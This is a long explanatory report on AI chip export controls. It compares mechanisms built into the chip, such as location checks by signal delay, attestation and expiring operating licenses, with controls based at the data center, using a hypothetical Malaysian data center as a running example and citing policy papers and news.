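# Controls built into AI chips and controls tied to data centers

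## Two places to put a control: the chip and the data center

Controls on AI computing limit who may use the specialized processors behind large AI models, in which countries, and for what purposes. Some rely on functions built into the processor, so they go wherever it goes. Others rely on the data center that houses it, and therefore on the company that runs the data center and the state where it is located. Most laws and proposals use both. The two kinds fail for different reasons, and a control that still works after a chip crosses a border may be ineffective once a government has taken over the data center.

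An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centers. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example. The controls cover "the chips which are used in data centres for AI training", as Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, puts it in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. They do not cover ordinary electronics, or even most military electronics. Heim points out that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine than to an AI chip.

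Governments have focused on these chips because they are easier to control than other parts of AI development, such as data, algorithms and finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Training takes large installations whose power use outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse a buyer, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs.

### From the maker to the user

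Nvidia designs its chips, and other firms fabricate and package them. A server builder such as Dell or Supermicro mounts the chips in servers, typically eight to a machine. The operator, the company that runs the data center, buys the servers directly or through a reseller, installs them, and decides who may use them. The customer may be the operator itself or a firm on another continent that rents computing time over a network.

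Each time AI chips change hands, someone can refuse the transfer. In November 2026, Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments of AI servers to buyers in Malaysia after a new US rule took effect on November 19, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, requires a license for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers these countries unusually prone to diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its license does not allow. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting duties, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

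Export licensing covers exports, which send goods out of the United States; re-exports, which send them from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which give them a new user or a new use inside the same foreign country. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that all three appear in a bill on AI chips that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced 42 to 2 in January 2026.

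Controls are usually weakest after a chip's first delivery. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts a case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company to buy them through a reseller, put them in a nearby data center so that inspectors would find them there, and later sent them on to China. The first delivery could have looked legitimate. The paper adds that neither exporters nor Commerce officials have a reliable way to learn who holds a chip after it has been exported.

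Renting a chip fits none of the three acts, because the chip neither moves nor changes owner. The November rule addresses renting indirectly. Exporters now need a license for chips going into any data center in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA puts that amount at about 750 H100s.

### Observing, proving and stopping

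People often use "controlling" a chip to mean one of three things. Observing means seeing where the chip is or roughly what it is doing. Proving means giving an outsider who does not trust the operator good evidence that a claim about the chip is true. Stopping means preventing the chip, or a particular user of it, from computing. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms in nearly the same way, into monitoring, verification and enforcement, although his enforcement category also includes penalties after the fact.

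Observation is the easiest of the three, and much of it already happens at the data center for commercial reasons. Cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. Facilities also meter their electricity, and a large training run shows up in the readings. The language model BLOOM, for example, drew about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. Software that analyzes power draw, network traffic and similar signals has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. The H100 chip itself also has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Nvidia included them for debugging, and a user can reach them through the firmware, the low-level software that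 starts the chip and controls its hardware, so they are weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat.

A record alone is not proof, because the operator usually wrote it. Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. At a data center, an inspector can visit and look. The chip-based equivalent is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement about its identity or state and an outsider checks the signature. CNAS's earlier report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests combining this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip whose contents the user cannot forge. A developer could then show how much computation a training run used without handing over code or data.

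At the data center, the operator can stop a customer's work simply by closing the account, or the authorities can cut the power. Stopping it from inside the chip requires an operating license, which is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid one, the chip stops or slows down. An operating license differs from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship the chip.

It helps to keep these functions apart when reading proposals, because opponents and supporters of chip controls tend to argue about different ones. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favors location checks, says that the software for them could not disable anything and that a chip moved to another country would keep computing as before. This responds to the worry about a remote kill switch, but it also means that finding a smuggled chip would not stop it from working. A regulator who can stop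 chips by withholding an operating license still has to find out which ones were smuggled.

### What each kind needs

A rough way to tell the two kinds of control apart is to ask whether a control could still work if someone secretly moved a server abroad and a new owner started using it. A chip-based control could, because it relies on functions inside the chip, but a site-based control would stop working once the server was moved, because it relies on a particular data center, its operator or the host state (the state where the data center is located).

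A control built into a smuggled chip can still work, but it may not, partly because the chip has to be intact. Smugglers have physical access to the chip, and commercial security features do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with that access, as both papers from CNAS acknowledge. How much protection is enough depends on the opponent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for defenses against physical attack by opponents potentially as capable as a state.

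The chip's keys must also stay secret. A chip identifies itself with an identity key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone who extracts that number can make another machine pass for the chip. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. They report up to 100% accuracy in recognizing the same chip. Their tests were small, so the method is promising but not yet ready to replace stored keys.

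A control built into a chip also needs someone outside the chip to run it. In a location check, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it, a server at a known place signals the chip and times the authenticated reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be. The check needs both the server and a network connection to it. An operating license needs an issuer. In the design of *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a regulator issues the licenses, and a chip without a current one does not run. The issuer is harder to do without than the network, because such licensing can work offline. Chip-based controls therefore commonly, but not always, need a network connection.

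A site-based control needs fewer things than a chip-based one, and all of them depend on people. Inspectors need access to the building. The operator has to keep honest records and act on what it knows about its customers. The host state has to be willing to let foreign rules apply on its territory or to enforce them itself.

Malaysia shows how much depends on that last condition. In June 2025 its trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act and that local data centers could decide whom they leased to, according to The Rakyat Post. By November 2026 the government's position had changed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promising "We will comply", and reports a pledge to tell operators not to host or serve blacklisted firms. But at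 the start of December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who had bought the chips, and he asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

A control inside the chip depends less on the operator and the host state, but it requires trust in other parties. The maker designs the security features, loads the keys and signs the firmware, so a user or government that distrusts the maker has no reason to trust a statement signed with the maker's keys. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees real promise in trusted execution environments but lists trust in the hardware vendor among the unsolved problems.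 CNAS, whose report makes the most developed case for chip-based controls among these sources, says they would need a way to track who owns each chip and, where required, inspections to check for tampering. Inspectors would need access to the site, so even this design depends partly on the site.

In a 2024 post, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, Heim argues that hardware mechanisms differ from software mainly in that they resist tampering better and apply from purchase onward. The second point matters because a buyer with something to hide will not volunteer to install a monitoring program later. He also cautioned against early enthusiasm for such mechanisms, and the engineering estimates support his caution. Current chips lack the necessary resistance to tampering. CNAS thought that leading firms could supply adequate hardware security in 18 months to four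 years, and Ansari cites an estimate of four further years before chips with such features are widespread enough to matter. He rates on-chip metering of computation as still in need of research and finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature.

An intermediate standard is to make chips tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find even if the chip can't prevent it. Tamper-evident chips are easier to build, and CNAS considers them sufficient where occasional inspections are possible, that is, where the host state cooperates.

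### Controls that are a bit of both

Several proposals fall between the two kinds. The location-check software that the CAIS Action Fund favors would use the chip's own means of authentication, but the chip's owner would install and control the program. If the owner removed it, the location checks would stop, and somebody would have to notice and follow up. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that reporters have already asked Nvidia about its Fleet Intelligence software in this connection. Firmware is also only code, but it comes much closer to a true chip-based control when the maker loads it before sale and the chip will not start without it.

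Devices fixed to the server or the rack raise the same difficulty. CNAS defines hardware-enabled mechanisms as secure components "embedded in AI chips or related hardware", so much depends on what counts as related hardware. One design that Ansari describes puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in and out. If nobody can separate the two without ruining the chip, the control travels with the chip. A network tap, a separate device that copies the data passing between chips so that others can check it, stays behind when the chips leave, so it is a site-based control even though it is hardware.

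Legislators have paid little attention to this distinction. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in mid-November 2026, would require a mechanism for tracking where exported chips are and would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company attestation is a firm's own declaration, not a statement signed by a chip. Any of the three would satisfy the same clause, but inspections depend on the inspector's access, attestations on the company's honesty, and signals on the chip's integrity.

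### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s, enough to fill 125 eight-chip servers, for its data center in Johor. Because the company is not American, the purchase needs a US license, which names the company, the site and the intended customers. The installation would exceed the November rule's threshold by about a third if the company rented all of it to Chinese firms. The operator switches the chips on, and for some months everything matches the license. Any of four things may then happen.

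The operator or a thief may sell some of the chips to someone in another country. Who would notice they were missing, how soon, and could anyone still prevent their use?

The chips may also stay in the same data center while a new customer uses them from abroad, perhaps through a shell company. Location checks would correctly show where the chips are, but identifying who is using them would require another kind of check.

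The Malaysian government, or whoever has replaced it, may seize the building with the staff and machines inside. Which controls would still restrict whoever seized it, and for how long?

Finally, Washington and Beijing may sign an agreement limiting large training runs, and Chinese inspectors may come to Johor to check whether these 1,000 American-designed chips have been used within the limits. What evidence could the inspectors accept when their rival designed the chips and their rival's ally or customer runs the building?

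## Checking where a chip is from its own replies

Some months after the Malaysian company switches on its 1,000 H100s, an American official may want to know whether they are still in Johor. If the company has sold the chips, it may not say so, and a visit takes time. A delay-based location check uses signed replies from the chips themselves. The sooner a reply reaches a server at a known place, the nearer the chip must be.

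The proposal goes back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They adapted methods that computer scientists had developed to check where cloud companies keep their customers' data. They also considered GPS, which is far more precise than timing a chip's replies, but GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and one research team faked them with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because a customer can disguise theirs with a proxy. The timing of a reply is harder to fake, provided that the reply comes from the right chip.

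### Which chip is answering

A chip's identity key is the secret half of a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone with the public half can check the signature without learning the secret. In practice, nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret half. At the factory, the maker ties the pair to a particular chip by issuing a certificate, which is a signed record of the chip's public key. A later design document with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes storing the certificate in a protected module on the chip and linking it to a registry of owners.

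Attestation uses the same kind of signature to report the chip's state. In Nvidia's version, an online service compares the chip's signed measurements of its own firmware and settings with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't show where the chip is, because the signature would be just as valid from Shenzhen as from Johor.

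### How far away the chip can be

The sources call the server at the known place a landmark. A check runs as follows:

1. The landmark picks a random number that it has not used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its identity key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

The number is new each time, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply. Tampering with the chip's clock does not help either, because only the landmark's clock times the exchange. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages. The later design document requires that this processor only relay what the AI chip has signed, because a processor with a copy of the key could answer from anywhere.

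The time gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ v × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Here v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have traveled, and the processing time is what the chip needs to sign. The division by two is there because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If signing takes a negligible time, the limits for replies of 4 and 10 milliseconds are these:

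| Round-trip time | Farthest distance in fiber | Farthest distance in vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |

The landmark should subtract only the shortest time in which a chip could sign. If it subtracts 3 milliseconds and the chip needs only 1, a dishonest owner can use the other 2 to keep the chip 200 km farther away by fiber. Subtracting nothing is safest, but it makes the circle somewhat wider.

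Suppose the official requires the chips in Johor to answer a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. They can do this easily because Johor is just across the strait. A chip in Shenzhen could not, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The 5,200 km round trip takes a signal 26 milliseconds in fiber and more than 17 even in a vacuum, not counting the time the chip needs to sign its reply.

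A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place. But that computer does not have the key, so it would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which again takes at least 17 milliseconds. Routing the traffic through a proxy or a private network service only makes the path longer.

### Delay on real networks

An owner can always delay the chip's reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route. This doesn't help the owner pass a test with a fixed time limit, because a slower reply only makes the chip look farther away and fail.

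Added delay is a bigger problem when landmarks are used to estimate a chip's location than when they are used only to limit how far away it could be. An owner can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than to others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which such attacks moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. IAPS therefore treats locating a chip anywhere in the world as a hard problem with several unsolved parts. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier, and IAPS recommends adding that function to chips as soon as possible.

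The speed of light sets a minimum delay, but most of the delay on the Internet comes from detours and queues. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A chip owner can avoid much of this extra delay by leasing dark fiber, spare cable that carries no public traffic. IAPS estimates that a private line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a firm with a large cluster of AI chips can afford.

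A safe limit on the one-way time therefore has to be calculated from the speed of light and the distances between places, and typical Internet delays are a poor guide. In IAPS's example, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so it is at most 933 km away and cannot be in China. If its owner resells it to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, so China is no longer ruled out. But Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, and a direct private fiber could bring the one-way time down to about 7 milliseconds. A regulator who set the limit at 10 milliseconds after looking at ordinary traffic would let that chip pass, while a limit of 5 would still catch it.

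Signals sent by radio or laser through air or space can also travel faster than light does in glass. Using 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, sets a limit that no technology can beat. But many chips that are where they should be would then fail the check, because ordinary connections are too slow to prove that the chips are close enough. After some trials with real connections, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. More landmarks near the chips would help, since shorter connections add less delay.

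The method in the later design document favors accuracy over certainty. Its landmarks first time messages among themselves and use the results to draw a curve that gives a likely maximum distance for each delay. About 95% of the observations fall within the curve. Each landmark then times the chip's replies, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest, and the system combines the distances from several landmarks into a probable region. The document cites research with a median error under 100 km, including work in Europe that used 80 landmarks. Because the curve is based on ordinary traffic, a chip on a private line could be farther away than the curve allows. According to the document, this attack would be costly, and checks of the network route should expose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but relatively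 imprecise.

How precisely a regulator needs to locate a chip depends on how close the data center is to places where the chip isn't allowed. Johor is an easy case, because no part of mainland China is within 1,500 km of it. Gdansk is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad, Russia, so a regulator checking a data center there would need landmarks very close by, or other evidence.

### If someone copies the key

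The argument about Shenzhen holds only if nothing but the chip can sign. If the owner extracted the chip's key, a computer in Johor could sign every random number within a millisecond or so while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The reply times would then reflect the computer's location instead of the chip's.

Tee and Happel propose a fingerprinting test in place of a stored key. The chip's many processing units compete to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint because it varies from chip to chip. The landmark sends a new starting number with each check, which changes how the units compete and makes an old fingerprint useless. Before sale, the maker would record how each chip responds to many such numbers.

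They tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s, which are similar to the H100, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each, or 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised the rate to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. This is a good result for two dozen chips, but telling apart the 1,000 in Johor would probably take more fingerprints from each chip, both before sale and at each check. No one has shown that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

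Speed is the more serious difficulty for a location check, and for now the fingerprint is better at telling chips apart than at locating them. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a reply from Shenzhen adds only about 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of that. An owner who could run the test 1% faster could hide the whole distance. Tee and Happel say that the running time has to be consistent and hard to shorten. They also require that no one can simulate a chip fast enough to answer in its place, but they have not yet shown this.

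### From the 2024 study to working H100s

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these prices extremely tentative. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate looks optimistic if regulators want good coverage near China's borders. Both estimates leave out what operators would spend on changing their networks and answering false alarms.

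A basic version of this check doesn't require redesigning the chip. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and a wider rollout would need a firmware update, some additional software and a network of landmarks. Transformer reports that the H100 demonstration used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a regulator might not have to install its own. The CAIS Action Fund also points to working H100 prototypes and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations opposed to the Chip Security Act want the method validated at global scale first.

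The prototypes answer the objection that an H100 cannot do this at all, but they don't show that the check would work against an owner who resists it or on a very large number of chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists questions that were still open in 2025, including how accurate landmarks can be in and around restricted countries, how to protect keys from the chip's owner, and how to defend landmarks against attackers who flood them with traffic.

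### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own product began mainly as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing optional software for operators to monitor their GPUs. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia had already privately demonstrated a location feature. An Nvidia official said that the feature would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, with results "on par with what other internet-based services can provide". Nvidia made the software generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026.

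The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, errors and software versions, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them to the operator and raises alerts. The service also runs the attestation check described above, once a day or on request, on chips that support it. These are Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. On the 1,000 H100s in Johor, Fleet Intelligence could monitor temperatures and workloads but not run the attestation check.

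It is less clear how the product establishes location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says that the operator creates the "compute zones" shown in the display, which may stand for data centers, states or countries, and assigns machines to them. A newly added machine has no zone until the operator picks one. The guide does not describe timing the chips' replies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* inferred from the zones that the software can detect where a chip is, but an auditor who gets only the zones would be relying on labels the operator assigned.

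Nvidia has nevertheless begun to use the tool against smuggling. Earlier in November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gave companies a reason to enroll. Enrollment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

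On November 30, 2026, Nvidia widened the requirement to all neoclouds, firms that specialize in renting out GPU computing, outside the United States. They must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. This count of enrolled chips is weak evidence about smuggling, since the operators who enrolled before the rule mostly did so by choice.

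TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no timetable and did not say how the company would verify locations during audits. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia disclosed no penalties either. It can, however, offer future supply to buyers that comply. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped his customers get approval for GPUs. The same incentive applies to a firm that plans to buy more chips next year, but not to a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery.

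### Whether the check would survive a sale

Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator at every stage. Someone with administrator rights on the server has to install the agent, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* instructions, and then enroll it with a code that the operator creates and can revoke. The agent's source code is public, which should reassure customers who fear hidden functions but also lets a dishonest operator study exactly what the program sends.

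A buyer of smuggled servers would also have administrator rights, and could remove the agent, wipe the disks or leave the machines disconnected from Nvidia's service. The chips would keep their identity keys, but nothing would request signatures from them. Fleet Intelligence is therefore not a chip-based control. It would keep working after diversion only if the new owner forgot to remove it. It is still of some use while the original operator is responsible for the chips, because an operator who has enrolled 1,000 chips has to explain why 80 of them have stopped reporting.

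If the maker builds the location check into the firmware, an owner might try to reinstall an older version without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but that the current protection is probably inadequate and new chips could be needed.

Even good firmware canngive the chip a network connection. Data centers normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the later design document calls for owners to open their firewalls to let the chips and landmarks communicate. The new owner of a smuggled chip would leave the firewall closed. The chip might still be able to answer, but no landmark would receive a reply.

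### When a chip does not answer

A chip cannot reply to a location check while it is being shipped or stored, because it has no power or network connection. It may spend weeks in that state before anyone installs it. Chips that an operator has removed for repair or keeps as spares cannot reply either. Some sites also stay off the Internet to keep intruders out, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves open how a location check could work there. A cable fault or an attack on the landmarks would also stop replies from getting through.

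If a regulator treated every missed reply as smuggling, the system would soon lose its credibility. With a million chips enrolled, even if only one daily check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day. The system in the later design document would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only when suspicious readings persist. It would also require owners to report when chips go offline for a legitimate reason, such as resale or retirement. But these reports are only the owner's word, and a smuggler could report a server as in storage while shipping it to China.

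A chip can also move without failing the check. Jakarta is about 900 km from Singapore, so a chip that left Johor for Jakarta could barely meet the limit of 10 milliseconds over a good line. The regulator would be more likely to notice the move if the landmark recorded each chip's usual reply time, because that time would jump from perhaps 1 millisecond to 9 or more. IAPS suggests watching for such jumps but cautions that a change of Internet provider can also cause them.

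Noticing that a chip is missing is much easier than finding it. If 80 of the chips in Johor stop replying, the official knows their serial numbers, their registered owner and the last day they replied. If the owner can't produce them when she asks, she has good reason to suspect diversion, but she can't tell from the missing replies where the chips went.

A late reply at least shows that the chip has power and a connection. But a reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore 40 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request only places the chip within 4,000 km by fiber, an area that includes Shanghai, southern India and northern Australia. Landmarks inside China could narrow the area if the chip answered them, but the Chinese authorities could seize or manipulate those landmarks. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to move the estimated position by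 about 700 km.

So in practice, a failed check usually produces a list of people to investigate. IAPS expects location data to help identify the shell companies and shippers that handled missing chips, and it expects the risk of exposure to deter firms that want to stay in business. It expects the check to be much less useful when the owner is a state that does not mind being caught. In either case, the missing chips can keep training models, because training requires fast connections between the chips but no connection to a landmark.

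## Chips that need permission to keep working

A location check can only report that the 80 chips are missing from Johor. An operating license could also stop them from working, because they would need a new signed permission whenever the old one ran out. A regulator, the chips' maker or a group of governments could issue the permissions.

Companies already sell products that work this way. CNAS compares operating licenses to the product keys that unlock paid software, and Ansari points to Intel On Demand, which unlocks features already built into Intel's processors. But an operating license for AI chips would have to withstand bypass attempts by people who have spent millions on smuggled hardware, not just by customers who want to avoid a fee.

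### From the license file to the halt

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that a maker could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each license is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a license number and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip stores the matching public key in its firmware and records the highest license number it has used.

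1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the maker signed its firmware and that the version is not older than the minimum recorded in protected memory.
2. It looks for a license. It accepts one only if the ID matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used, the allowance is a sensible number and the signature is valid.
3. It records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
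4. It computes normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it shows an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last just under seven days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The owner can load several licenses in advance so that work does not stop between them. Petrie chose clock cycles because they roughly measure how long the chip has been running, and regulators can easily write rules about time.

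The record of used licenses prevents an owner from loading the same file every week forever. It has to survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to rewrite it. Petrie suggests storing it in tiny one-way fuses on the chip, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each license used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licenses that last about 18 days.

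*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that needs no record. The chip generates a new random number for each request, and the issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number. As in a location check, the new number makes old messages useless. The meter starts at zero whenever the power comes on, goes up with each valid license, and goes down by one with each operation.

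### Carrying a license to an offline chip

The chip needs no network connection for either version. A license is only data, and its signature exposes any change made in transit. For the firmware version, an operator could email the regulator a list of the offline chips' IDs, or enter them in a web portal, and then load the returned licenses from a memory stick. The later version needs an extra trip to bring the chips' random numbers to the issuer, which can't sign licenses without them. For emergencies, Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand. He would also make licenses valid for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips at once.

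He estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, enough for about 600 random numbers of the length he proposes. But the largest version of his design has 10,000 circuits that each generate one, which comes to 160 kilobytes. Either amount fits easily on a memory stick. The harder problem is that a site kept offline to protect its secrets would have to let these files out of the building, and a guard can't tell a list of random numbers from encrypted stolen data.

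Offline delivery also helps dishonest owners. Suppose the Johor company has sold its 80 missing chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. It can keep applying for their licenses and email the files to the buyer. Each license specifies a chip but not a location, so the chips will keep running in Shenzhen until someone finds out. Petrie notes that smugglers would have to file false applications, and that a regulator whose inspectors found chips missing could stop issuing licenses for them.

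Operating licenses are most useful against theft, because the registered owner has good reason to report the loss. If the registered owner is the smuggler, the issuer would need other evidence before each renewal, such as an inspection or a location check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate the location check, in which a chip enters a restricted mode if it can't confirm that it is close enough to a trusted landmark. But whoever runs the landmarks could restrict a lawful chip by ignoring its messages.

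### Expiring permissions and stop orders

A maker could also build chips that keep working until they receive a signed order to stop. Lawful owners would probably prefer this, because a failure at the issuer would leave their chips running. But it doesn't work on diverted chips, because the new owner can keep them off the network or block the order. An expiring license stops a chip even when no message reaches it, which is why Petrie and colleagues call it the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

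A diverted chip keeps working until its existing permission runs out. With the firmware version, if the Johor company has saved four unused seven-day licenses for each of the 80 chips, the buyer gets another four weeks of use even if the regulator stops issuing licenses on the day of the sale. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing new ones. The later version handles this better because cutting the power clears the meter, so a chip unplugged and shipped abroad arrives with no allowance.

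Shorter licenses cut off diverted chips sooner but give lawful operators less time to deal with an outage. If licenses lasted one day, a fault at the issuer over a weekend could stop every lawful chip, but three-month licenses could give smugglers time to complete a long training run.

### Three designs

The license can look much the same in all of these systems, but the systems differ in where the hardware checks it and how hard it is for the owner to bypass the check.

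| Design | Where the check happens | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | In thousands of places on the AI chip | A new chip design | All blocks may share a flaw, and no barrier surrounds them |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | In a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip | New hardware or a retrofit | Everything depends on one processor and its enclosure |
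| Existing counters | In functions the chip already has | Mainly firmware and some added logic | Nvidia did not build the counters to resist tampering |

Petrie's security blocks are small circuits spread over the whole chip. Each block generates its own random numbers, checks its own licenses and keeps its own meter. It also does one simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. When the meter reaches zero, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless.

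A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once, because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits nearby. The blocks need only the issuer's public key, which is part of the circuit, so they hold no secret that anyone could steal.

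Many blocks do not help if they all have the same flaw. A mistake in the signature check would be present in all 10,000 blocks, and whoever found it could unlock the whole chip. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs, some with different kinds of cryptography and some with none. This is sensible, but it gives engineers more to test, and he concedes that even one kind of block could complicate the chip's layout.

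In the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design mentioned earlier, a guarantee processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and checks the license. Because all data passes through this second processor, it could let ordinary work continue and require a license only for very large training runs. It could also count the operations that went into a model and sign a record of the total.

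The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months or so, which would make the update a kind of operating license too. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses in it. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that no one can set it off over a network.

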